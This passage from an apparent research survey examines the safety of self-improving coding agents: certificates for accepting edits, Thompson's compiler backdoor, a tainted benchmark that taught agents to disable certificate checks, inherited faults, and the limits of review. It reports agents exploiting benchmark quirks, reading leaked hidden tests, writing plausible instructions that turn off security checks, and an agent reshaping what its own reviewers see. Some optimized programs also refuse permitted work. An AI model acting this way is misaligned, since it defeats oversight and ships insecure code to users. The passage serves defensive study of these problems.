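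Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and editing method, 21 of which showed significant gains on the tasks used in the search. They disabled the parts of each edited scaffold that exploited quirks of the benchmark, and gave the original scaffold as much computation as the edited one. On average, exploiting quirks accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for another 14%. An AI agent looked for the quirks and a person checked its findings, so they may have missed some, and the true share could be higher. The result varied widely by benchmark, and on SWE-bench they found such quirks in only one of five significant gains.

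The clearest case was LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven. It was the right answer each time, and all three editing methods found this pattern.

Testing on separate questions did not reveal the trick, because they contained the same pattern. With one edited scaffold, a very small model correctly answered all 53 test questions that had this option, but only 31% of the other 71. Choosing the final version using a separate set of tasks was also unreliable, raising the final test score in 10 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark and lowering it in 6.

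### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, replace the Gödel machine's proof of usefulness with a statistical test. Their Statistical Gödel Machine can use any method to propose changes. One round goes as follows:

1. The proposer suggests a change, and a cheap screening test on a little data decides whether it deserves a full test.
2. The system freezes the candidate, the current version, the testing rule and the risk of error it will tolerate.
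3. It compares the two versions on fresh data that played no part in the proposal or the screening.
4. It computes a certificate and adopts the candidate only if the evidence for a gain is strong enough.
5. It deducts the tolerated risk from a total budget, whether or not the candidate passed.

One certificate is a lower bound on the true gain. For each test item $i$, let $X_i$ be the new version's score minus the old version's, with possible values from $a$ to $b$. If $\hat{\mu}$ is the average of $n$ such differences and $\alpha$ is the tolerated risk, the bound is

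$$\text{LCB} = \hat{\mu} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The system adopts the candidate if the bound is above zero, and a candidate that does not help passes with probability at most $\alpha$. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, $a=-1$ and $b=1$. With 50 tasks and $\alpha=0.05$, a candidate must gain about 35 percentage points to pass. Certifying a 5-point gain takes about 2,400 tasks. Tests designed for particular kinds of data can need far fewer.

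The other main certificate works like a series of bets. The system starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by $1 + \lambda X_i$ after each comparison, where $\lambda$ is the share of its wealth that it stakes on the new version. If the change does not help, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, so the system can check repeatedly and stop as soon as the wealth reaches that threshold. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the wealth must reach 20, which takes 17 wins in a row, or more comparisons if there are losses.

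In the paper's first version, the wealth carried over from one candidate to the next, so a useless edit could have passed because of evidence gathered for an earlier, useful one. In the revised paper's simulations, each certificate starts again from 1.

A fixed risk per test is not enough for a long run. If 40 useless edits each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. The system therefore divides a total risk $\delta$ among its tests. The first version gave test $t$ of a planned $B$ a share of

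$$\delta_t = \frac{\delta}{t\,(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{B})}.$$

The revised experiments instead use

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

for the $k$th full test. For $\delta = 5\%$, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however long the run lasts. Proposals that fail the screening use none of the budget. If every certificate is valid, the chance that the system ever adopts a change that does not raise the true score is at most $\delta$.

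### What the error limit costs

The first version reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, an image-recognition benchmark. In the revision, Wu and colleagues explain that this gain was measured against a different baseline and that a matched comparison gives 1.5 points. They also stopped counting two other reported successes because their own published bounds did not support them.

In one of the newer, more careful experiments, the system tuned a program for numerical integration in 2,000 runs. With screening alone, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one harmful change, and with full tests none did. Full tests raised the final success rate only slightly, from 75.8% to 77.7%, and took 8.9 times as many comparisons. With a stricter accuracy target, screening alone made no errors and reached the same result as full tests with less than a third of the computation.

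Wu and colleagues also simulated runs of 40 proposals, in which the useful edits had known gains. They compared the Statistical Gödel Machine with a system that allowed a 5% risk on every full test. The table shows averages over 2,000 runs for two of the four settings.

| Largest available gain | Rule | Runs that adopted a useless or harmful edit | Useful edits adopted per run | Comparisons per run |
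|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% risk per test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Shared risk budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | 5% risk per test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | Shared risk budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 6,737 |

The shared budget prevented most errors, but when gains were small it also blocked three quarters of the useful edits. Nearly all the errors it prevented were edits with no effect, so it prevented little harm.

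Late tests are especially hard to pass. At the tenth full test, an edit with a gain of 0.10, meaning that the new version wins 55% of the comparisons, had a 4.6% chance of passing. No test with the same risk and limit of 512 comparisons could do better than 14.6%. Wu and colleagues prove that in settings like this one, the system will adopt only finitely many edits even if it runs forever.

They also tried the method on a real image classifier. In each round, the system trained three new versions at different learning rates, chose the one that did best on development images, and tested it with 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. The first candidate gained 11.9 points and passed. The second gained 0.4 points on the development images but was 0.02 points worse in the full test, so the system kept the current version. On 12,804 other images, the rejected candidate was ahead by only 0.04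 points. One run with two tests cannot show how well the error limit holds over many rounds.

The risk budget itself is standard statistics. In the simulations, an existing rule for dividing risk made exactly the same decisions.

### Scoring edits before they run

Tests this large take a lot of compute, so it helps to choose carefully which edits to test. Darzi and colleagues do this by predicting scores from diffs.

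Before the search, the system makes 96 trial edits and tests each four times on 16 tasks. A language model turns the text of each diff into a list of 1,536 numbers, which a random projection reduces to eight. The system then fits a linear formula that predicts the edited agent's solve rate from those eight numbers and the parent's solve rate. In each of 24 search steps, the system proposes eight edits and tests only the one with the highest predicted solve rate.

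The predictions are weak. On trial edits left out of the fit, the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The trial edits also use 6,144 of the 9,280 task attempts in a Polyglot run. But the numbers taken from the diff seem to help. On Polyglot, the same search using only the parent's score did about 5 points worse with both models. On HumanEval+, it did 2.8 points worse with GPT-4o (95% interval 0.7 to 5.0) and 1.3 points worse with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the Sonnet gap could be chance.

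Testing fewer versions also reduces how much luck inflates the winning score. On Polyglot, this search chose its winner from 25 versions and the Huxley-style search chose from 145, both using 64 tasks. If every version had a true solve rate of 60%, the best score would exceed that rate by about 12 points on average among 25 versions and about 16 among 145, under the same assumptions as before. Darzi and colleagues therefore report the winners' scores on 145 other tasks.

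### When self-changes destroy the ability to learn

An edit may improve the score today but make the system worse at learning from data later. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when this happens. Its original title was *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*.

One standard for reliable learning requires that, given enough examples, the learner's error will very probably be close to the lowest error that any rule in its family can achieve. The same number of examples must be enough whatever the source of the data. Whether a family meets this standard depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way.

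In one of the paper's examples, a learner uses the sign of a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes. Polynomials of degree up to $d$ can produce any labeling of $d+1$ points. With ten training points, a learner that raises the degree to nine can fit any labels, including random ones, so its perfect score is no evidence that it will classify new points correctly. Each increase in degree may look like an improvement on the training points.

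The main theorem concerns $G$, the union of all the families that the system can reach through its own edits. Reliable learning remains possible if and only if there is a finite $K$ such that

$$\text{VC}(G) \le K.$$

Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough, because a system that can turn into any of infinitely many rules may have an infinite VC dimension even though each fixed rule has a VC dimension of zero.

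The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source and that the error on each example lies between 0 and 1. The system edits one kind of component at a time, or the designers count every combination of edits in $G$. The system makes an edit only after proving that the edit immediately raises its own utility.

The proof that a system will destroy its own ability to learn needs stronger assumptions. An edit that adds capacity without hurting the fit must always be available, and the utility function must directly reward capacity, which few designers would have it do. Without that reward, a system with no limit on capacity could still lose the guarantee, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

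Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a rule with two conditions for accepting an edit:

$$\hat{R}_V(h_{new}) \le \hat{R}_V(h_{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau) \quad \text{and} \quad H_{new} \subseteq G_{K(m)}.$$

Here $\hat{R}_V$ is the error on separate validation data, $\varepsilon_V$ is an allowance for chance, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. The second condition keeps the new family $H_{new}$ inside a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most $K(m)$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. If the error starts at 40%, the lowest possible error is 10% and $\tau$ is 1 percentage point, the system can accept at most 30 edits.

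The system may reuse the validation data, because $\varepsilon_V$ covers every rule in the fixed family at once. But the designers must set the family and the thresholds before looking at that data, and the system must not be able to weaken the rule.

The finite limit is easy to meet in theory but of little use for today's coding agents. With a frozen, deterministic model and a scaffold of at most 100 kilobytes, there are at most about $2^{800{,}000}$ possible agents, so the VC dimension of their yes-or-no answers is at most about 800,000. This satisfies the theorem, but a useful guarantee would need many times 800,000 test tasks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that practical measures of capacity are still an open problem. They also note that large neural networks often learn well despite enormous capacity, so learning can still succeed without the worst-case guarantee.

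*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety. It treats human feedback and other safety training as learning signals, which might stop working on an agent that has changed itself too much. The theorem allows for this possibility but does not indicate how likely it is.

### What a certificate leaves open

A statistical certificate applies only to the chosen score on the chosen tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the log markers would probably have passed any of these tests, because its edit reliably raised the score, and more data would have strengthened its certificate. The LiveMath trick would also pass on new questions with the same pattern.

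The guarantee for the image classifier covers only its pool of 49,968 test images. Wu and colleagues warn that a system could learn such a pool through repeated feedback and improve on it without improving on other images. Tasks can also change after the test, but *Bad Genius* (2026) notes that recent work on certifying scaffold updates from limited data assumes a fixed distribution of tasks.

A certificate also does not cover effects that the score does not measure, such as a skipped permission check. Even for effects that the score does measure, the Statistical Gödel Machine limits how often it accepts bad edits, but not how much damage one of them can do.

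An auditor can recompute a certificate if the system saves the frozen versions, the test items and the results, as Wu and colleagues did for the image classifier. The record must also include the failed tests. Suppose a useless edit would do as well as the candidate 2% of the time. That result would pass on the first test, where the allowance is 2.5%, but not on the tenth, where it is 0.045%. If the record left out nine earlier failures, the auditor would wrongly approve the edit.

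## Faults passed from one version of an agent to the next

An acceptance test can reject an edit only for what it measures at the time, and later versions inherit any faults it misses. Compilers, which translate source code into the executable code a computer runs, can have an extreme form of this problem. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version builds the next. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a flaw can pass down this chain without appearing in the source code.

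### Thompson's compiler

Thompson began with a harmless case. In C, \v stands for the vertical tab character, whose code is 11. To add \v to the C compiler, he wrote the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiled it. With the resulting compiler, he could replace the number in the source with \v. The source then defined \v only as \v, but each new compiler still handled it correctly because the compiler used to build it supplied the number.

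A back door can survive in the same way. Thompson changed the compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that put both changes into the new executable whenever the compiler translated its own source. He could then delete both from the source. People who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source, using the altered executable, still got an altered compiler.

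Wheeler recounts in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson actually built this compiler but never released it to the public. A bug made it one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Its users noticed the growth and tinkered until the self-copying broke, but Thompson wasn't sure they ever realized what they had found.

### Wheeler's check

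Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect such flaws from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It needs the source of the suspect compiler, the source of its parent (the compiler that built it) and a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the parent's source with the unrelated compiler.
2. Use the result to compile the suspect compiler's source.
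3. Compare the new executable with the suspect one, bit for bit.

The first step produces machine code that differs from the original parent's, since two compilers rarely translate a program identically. But if both translations are correct, the two parents do the same job, so they must produce the same output from the same source. If the suspect executable contains something that its source does not, the two outputs will differ.

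The check assumes that the unrelated compiler doesn't carry the same hidden flaw. It may be slow or have other defects, as long as these don't affect the result. The parent must be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, and the tester must reproduce the original build exactly. When Wheeler tried this on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, the first results did not match. GCC's executable contained the name of the folder in which it was built, and its build procedure failed to recompile one library. Once he corrected for both, the files were identical.

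A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source, including the versions between the first and the last. Wheeler describes an attacker who adds malicious code to version 2 and removes it from version 3. If version 2 compiles version 3, the flaw can survive in the executable of version 3, and a reviewer who compares only the sources of versions 1 and 3 would miss it.

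Flaws are harder to hide in an agent's scaffold than in a compiler. Wheeler notes that Thompson's attack does not apply directly to code that a computer runs from source, because there is no separate executable to hide in. The scaffolds discussed here are mostly Python files and written instructions, so an inherited flaw in them is visible in the text. But an instruction that looks sensible in the scaffold can still make the agent write unsafe code elsewhere.

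### A tainted benchmark

Roesner and Kohno tested whether somebody who controls only a benchmark could cause this. They built five small programming tasks that involved fetching data over HTTPS. A program normally checks a server's certificate so that an attacker on the network can't impersonate the server. In the tainted benchmark, only code that skipped this check could pass the tests. A clean benchmark had the same tasks but let properly written code pass.

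Each system improved itself on one of the two benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed only twelve rounds of self-modification, the Self-Improving Coding Agent four and Hyperagents five. The team then gave each resulting agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each, in which the check would have caused no trouble.

| System | Model | Unsafe solutions after tainted benchmark | Unsafe solutions after clean benchmark |
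|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 60 | not tested |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

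The Darwin Gödel Machine was the hardest to affect. Its diagnosis prompt calls for general improvements to the agent, and in early trials the agent never produced a tool that wrote unsafe code. Roesner and Kohno therefore changed the prompt to encourage tools that supply reusable code, which an outside attacker could not have done. Even then, the result depended on the model. With Qwen3.5, the agent built an unsafe tool and used it on the ordinary tasks. With gpt-oss-120b, it built such a tool in one of two runs but never used it. With Sonnet 4.5, its tools left the check on by default.

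The other two systems needed no such change. Both wrote new instructions for their own coding agents, some of which sounded reasonable. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that code should offer a way to turn off the check "when needed", and then turned it off in all 30 solutions. An auditor who read only the instruction might have judged it harmless.

Hyperagents needed only one repair, which was unrelated to the attack. Its test environment kept the hidden tests and reference solutions in the project's version history, where Sonnet 4.5 found them in early trials. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had the same leak. Roesner and Kohno removed it from both systems, and the developers of Hyperagents confirmed the problem. The older models in the published experiments may never have exploited it.

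The affected agents also skipped the check in tasks that mainly concerned something else, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's coordinates. They skipped it in 13 to 15 of 15 solutions when the task mentioned HTTPS, and in 10 to 15 when only the web address showed it. A second benchmark, about verifying signed data, had a less consistent effect. Out of 48 ordinary solutions, agents from the modified Darwin Gödel Machine left out the signature check in 43, those from Hyperagents in 35 and those from the Self-Improving Coding Agent in 15. The original agents never left it out.

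These experiments show what is possible under favorable conditions. Every task in the tainted benchmark pushed toward the same flaw, and Roesner and Kohno don't know whether a few such tasks hidden in a large benchmark would have the same effect. They also dropped three of their first five flaws after preliminary tests, and a fourth, a planted back door, rarely took hold. The models treated the back door as specific to the task, but they readily reused the familiar code for turning off a certificate check.

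### How long the contamination lasted

Roesner and Kohno then let one affected agent from each system keep improving for four to ten more rounds on different benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 ordinary solutions were still unsafe afterwards.

| Benchmark for the later rounds | Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tainted one again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
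| Its clean counterpart | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One that penalizes this exact flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had no effect because code that skips the certificate check also works when the certificate is valid, so removing the instruction did not improve the score. The general security benchmark included a task on certificates, but its wording did not mention HTTPS, and the agents passed it about half the time without triggering the faulty behavior.

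Only a benchmark designed around the known flaw helped. With it, only Hyperagents removed the cause completely, by deleting the instruction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent rewrote its instruction so that the check stayed on by default. The Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but still sometimes used the unsafe one. An owner who did not know what the flaw was could not have built this benchmark.

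Prevention looks more promising than repair, though the evidence is thin. The Darwin Gödel Machine's original prompt seems to have protected it, but its designers wrote the prompt to avoid overfitting, not to improve security. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the scaffold from those of the model. Security-related task names worked against the signature flaw but not reliably against the certificate flaw. An added model that reviewed each edit for security approved the bad one in the first round and flagged it in the second. Ordinary code scanners would easily catch a disabled certificate check, though perhaps not a subtler flaw. Roesner and Kohno also suggest pairing any outside benchmark with an internal one that rewards secure code, which would counteract the tainted score in every round.

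### Failures that outlast their own repair

Inherited faults can arise without an attacker. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly optimize small programs that check permissions. (This is a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.) Every starting program was correct, and most of the optimization aimed to make the programs more efficient.

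One such optimization stores the result of a permission check and repeats the check only when the user's access token changes. This is safe at first and passes every test. Later, the service starts letting one user delegate permission to another. If the first user's permission ends, the delegate's token stays the same, so the optimized program keeps acting on the stored result. The program has become unsafe without any change to its code, while the slower original remains correct because it checks every time.

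The team introduced changes of this kind after four rounds of fully tested optimization. These changes exposed unsafe behavior in 22 of the 24 programs optimized by GPT-5.6 Sol. Programs optimized by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those optimized by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

Whether the unsafe programs survived depended on the rule for choosing among versions. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 searches with archive and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar framework, OpenEvolve. In 22 of them, the search still chose an unsafe program after 100 edits, even though its archive held a correct one, because it relied on the score the unsafe program had earned under the old rules. When the team rescored the same archives with current tests, all 48 chosen programs passed those tests, but six were still unsafe on separate tests with new combinations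 of events. The Red Queen Gödel Machine guards against the same mistake by erasing scores when its evaluator changes.

In another comparison, the system applied the new test only to the version it was about to edit, and 22 of 72 searches still ended with an unsafe program in use. When it applied the test to the version it was about to run, none did, as measured by the original tests.

A system can also detect a failure and keep running the failed program anyway. Many searches keep the current version when no proposal passes, which makes sense only if the current version works. An experiment compared this rule with one that returns to the original program, using 42 cases for each of two models. In each case, both rules started with the same failed program and the same two proposed repairs. Both repairs failed in 14 of the 84 cases. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning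 to the original made all 14 safe.

After six rounds of repair, 14 of 42 programs were still unsafe when the model edited the failed version, compared with one when it edited the original. Most of that gap came from Qwen3 Coder, and stronger models repaired most programs from either starting point.

Systems that updated safely, either by running the full tests on every version or by rolling back to an earlier version that passed the current tests, still ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run. That figure leaves out the cost of testing, which can exceed the savings if a program runs only a few times. If no version passes, Zhang and colleagues recommend pausing. Their results assume that somebody writes down the new rules and tests them correctly, and that the original program was correct, which is rarely true of a large coding agent.

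### PRECEPT: making secure habits last

A bad lesson can last for many versions because the system writes it into the scaffold. However, *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents often fail to keep good lessons. The study ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code on the same small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When shown a failing security test, the agents repaired the code 85.7% of the time. In a new session, they made the same type of mistake in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the failure. None of the agents that saw the failure had recorded the repair on its own, though all had memory features.

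Guo and colleagues call the missing ability security self-improvement. Let $B_t$ be the part of the agent that learning can change, after $t$ updates, and $B_\varnothing$ the unmodified agent. $P$ is the share of attempts that produce working code, and $J$ is the share that produce code that is both working and secure. Their definition has four conditions:

- The agent learns only from its own attempts on training tasks, their test results and any reference fixes, with no guidance written for particular tasks.
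- A lesson from one failure makes the same type of mistake less frequent in later sessions.
- $J$ rises on kinds of task that played no part in the learning.
- Working code does not become much rarer, so $P(B_t) \ge P(B_\varnothing) - \epsilon$ for every $t$, with $\epsilon$ set to 3 percentage points.

The last condition compares each version with the original agent. If the system compared each version only with its predecessor, ten updates that each lost 3 points could add up to a loss of 30.

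PRECEPT meets these conditions with a library of written security principles, which the agent reads before coding. The library begins with published advice for human programmers, which is often too general to help. After each round of attempts, the system determines whether a principle was missing, unread, misapplied or too strict. It then drafts a revision that specifies the situation, the required check and the behavior that must remain allowed. It keeps the revision if fresh attempts do better with it than without it by at least half a standard error, a low threshold that lets some useless revisions through. The system also records the source of every change and the step that made it.

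The three agents ran for 56 to 71 steps and kept 14 to 17 versions of their libraries. On new kinds of task, 97.1% to 98.5% of their working code passed the security tests, compared with 79.7% to 81.9% without the library. The best competing method reached 87.7%. These figures exclude the many attempts that failed altogether. Codex produced working code in about 51% of attempts with or without the library, but the share that was both working and secure rose from 41.7% to 50.6% with the library. When the agents had the library for a later task, they repeated the same type of mistake in 11.5% of attempts, compared with 26.7% without it.

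The library also acquired a fault of its own from a principle learned on tasks about leaking information. The principle recommended a particular way to fill in text templates, but it also matched an unrelated group of tasks whose templates used different punctuation, and it broke the code there. On those tasks, attempts that opened the principle failed the ordinary tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for attempts that did not. The overall limit on lost working code did not prevent this because it applies to the average over all tasks.

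The gains disappeared in larger projects. On 48 tasks from real Python repositories, 13.0% of Codex's working code was secure with a library learned on such tasks, compared with 13.5% without one. About half of the flaws the team examined required knowledge of the particular project. Codex also made most of its edits long after it had last read a principle.

PRECEPT relies on its tests being trustworthy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it could accept a harmful principle if a task's tests reward insecure code, as in Roesner and Kohno's benchmark. They propose requiring a gain on tasks from several independent contributors, but they haven't tested this defense.

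### Could Wheeler's check work for agents?

Wheeler's check needs a deterministic builder, but a language model usually gives a different answer each time. Two of Roesner and Kohno's runs with the same model and the same tainted benchmark produced tools with different names and default settings. An independently rebuilt agent would almost never match the original bit for bit, even if both were sound.

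If a system saves every edit its model proposed, an auditor can apply those edits in order to the original agent and compare the result with the agent now in use. This rebuild is deterministic because the saved edits are fixed inputs. The comparison would expose a change that somebody made outside the record, but not a bad edit that the model proposed.

To find bad edits, an auditor would have to compare what two agents do. Wheeler faced a similar problem with computer chips, because real chips have small defects and no two are identical. He suggested a looser test of equality but warned that it would raise false alarms. For software, he accepted inexact matches only if the differences cannot change behavior, which is very hard to show when an attacker may have chosen them.

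Comparing behavior also covers only the tasks in the sample. Roesner and Kohno could see 30 unsafe solutions against none because they knew which check to look for. If a fault appears in one task out of 10,000, a sample of 3,000 random tasks would miss it 74% of the time. Wheeler's comparison finds a hidden addition whatever triggers it, because the extra code is in the file even when it does nothing.

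The rebuilt agent would also need a different benchmark. Two models in the Self-Improving Coding Agent picked up the same habit from the same tainted tasks, so a rebuild that changed only the model would have picked it up too. The benchmark is in this respect like a compiler's source code, which Wheeler's check takes as given. But agents that improve on different benchmarks will also differ for legitimate reasons, and an auditor would have to tell those differences apart from faults.

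An auditor could use the original agent as a simpler reference by running it and the current version on the same tasks, then using a code scanner to flag unsafe patterns that only the current version produces. In Roesner and Kohno's tests, the original agent never skipped the certificate or signature check on ordinary tasks, and in the permission experiments the original program stayed correct when the optimized ones failed. The comparison would have caught the disabled certificate checks, but it would miss flaws that the scanner does not recognize and any that the original agent already had.

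## What reading the code changes can and cannot reveal

Most of the self-modifications described so far are edits to text, so an auditor can read them without knowing how neural networks work.

### The case for a readable history

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, cite its record of code changes and evaluations as one of their main safeguards. They call the record complete and auditable, and it lets them return to an earlier version or analyze a run afterwards. They also promised to publish the diffs, prompts, settings and full agent logs. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the agents, though they never used the agents in real development work.

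A lineage makes it quick to find the edit that caused a fault. If version 100 fails a test that version 0 passed, an auditor can test version 50, then version 25 or 75 depending on the result, and reach the responsible edit in about seven steps. The auditor then reads one diff instead of a hundred. This works if the fault persists once it appears. Language models give varying answers, so each step may take several runs.

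Undoing an edit restores the files but does not reverse all of its effects. Later edits may have copied the fault, as later skills did in the library that Shang and colleagues tried to repair. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to interpret. Reading the changes would then help little, even though the record would still be complete.

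### A prompt edit with a hidden cost

A programming language defines what each line of code does, so a skilled reader can often work out the effect of a code edit. Nothing similar defines how a sentence in a prompt affects a language model.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a length limit that the company added to its coding agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. The limit was meant to make a new model less wordy. It allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the limit on April 16, 2026.

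Users were already complaining about declining quality, partly because of earlier changes. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit on April 20. The added text was easy to understand, but reading it would not have revealed the drop.

This matters for self-improving agents because some, such as the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents, mostly edit instructions. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, a model that reviewed edits for security approved a harmful one in the first round.

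Code edits can also mislead readers. The diff that removed the log markers in node 114 looked like routine cleanup because the program that needed them was somewhere else.

### Harm that no single edit contains

Suppose an agent makes three edits to its scaffold. The first saves every command's output to a folder so that later tasks can reuse it. The second prints all settings, including passwords, when a command fails, to make errors easier to diagnose. The third attaches the folder to bug reports that the agent posts on a public website. Each edit is useful, but together they publish the passwords. A reviewer reading the third diff would have to remember the other two to notice the leak.

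Checking every combination is impractical, since a lineage of 100 edits contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Reviewers would do better to read the resulting scaffold, or at least the parts that handle files, passwords and network access.

Anthropic's length limit was partly a problem of this kind, because it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Two other faulty changes affected different users at different times that spring. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

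Small faults also accumulate. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) used 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from real Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, starting once from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Their average success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes, and it dropped in all ten combinations of agent and model. Most of the drop came from tests that the agents' earlier changes had left failing. An auditor could detect this damage by rerunning the old tests, without reading any diffs.

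### More code than people can read

According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. If agents let one engineer contribute 4,500 lines a day, a colleague who read 400 lines an hour would need more than 11 hours to review them.

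*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) notes that human review capacity has not grown as fast as code output. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 56% said they inspect the diffs, 55% found large changes hard to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looks plausible. These figures are self-reported, and developers may read less thoroughly than they say. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code.

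### How many faults model reviewers find

Language models that review code changes can miss most of the problems human reviewers find. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models 350 proposed code changes in which human reviewers had already flagged problems. Given only the diff, the models found 15% to 31% of those problems. All eight did worse when they also received the contents of the changed files and other context.

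Models have improved since, but in a November benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems still caught only about a third of the known defects. *CR-Bench-v2* recommends using them to assist human reviewers, not to decide which changes go in. One product, Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects, so a team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments would overrate it. The figures depend partly on other models, which wrote the reference comments and judged the reviews, and may not apply to other programming languages.

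A reviewer may find a fault and still accept the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong. At its high effort setting, the smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches, although its reviews had named the defect in 16 of them. A person who read the comments could have stopped those 16 patches, which an automatic gate that reads only the verdict would have let through.

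Combining human and AI review does not necessarily improve results. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers worked with AI-written reviews. They found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

A bug at Anthropic shows how much context can matter in code review. In March 2026 the company changed Claude Code to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. Instead, the software deleted it at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things. The change passed several human and automated reviews as well as the tests, and the cause took over a week to find. Anthropic later tested two models on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is weak evidence about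 the value of context because it comes from one bug, tested after the fact. Kumar found that extra context hurt, so the benefit probably depends on the model and on which files it gets.

These studies mostly concern ordinary software, not agents' edits to themselves. Self-modification could be harder to review because the search keeps the edits that pass. If an agent proposes nine harmful edits and a reviewer catches a third of them, about six enter the scaffold, and the agent may use them when it writes later edits.

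### Ouroboros: models review every core edit

Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe an agent that edits its own core code under model review. An edit goes through these steps:

1. Simple automatic checks look at the version number, the size of the code and the handling of private data.
2. The system computes a fingerprint of the diff, a short code that changes if any character of the diff changes.
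3. Several language models review the diff against a written constitution, which the agent cannot delete or replace. If too few reviewers respond, the edit cannot pass.
4. In the strictest mode, another reviewer considers the edit's effects on the whole codebase.
5. The system computes the fingerprint again and aborts if the diff has changed since the review.

The fingerprint ensures that the code the reviewers approved is the code that goes live. It adds nothing to the quality of their judgment.

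The longest-running public copy, Hope, started in February 2026 and talks with people by chat, voice and email. By August 6 it had made 1,085 self-modification commits (saved sets of edits) in 161 days, and its code had grown to about 176,000 lines. Reviewers had examined 1,522 attempted edits and had recently been blocking 63.5% of attempts. That rate doesn't show whether they block the right edits. Planting known faults among the edits would test that.

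In one case, Hope's reviews of its own code kept failing because the material was too long for the reviewing model. Hope replaced the program that assembled the material with one that selects files partly by how connected they are to the rest of the code. The repair went through review like any other edit, but Hope had still helped decide what later reviews would include. Harmful code in a file that few others use could be among the first things left out.

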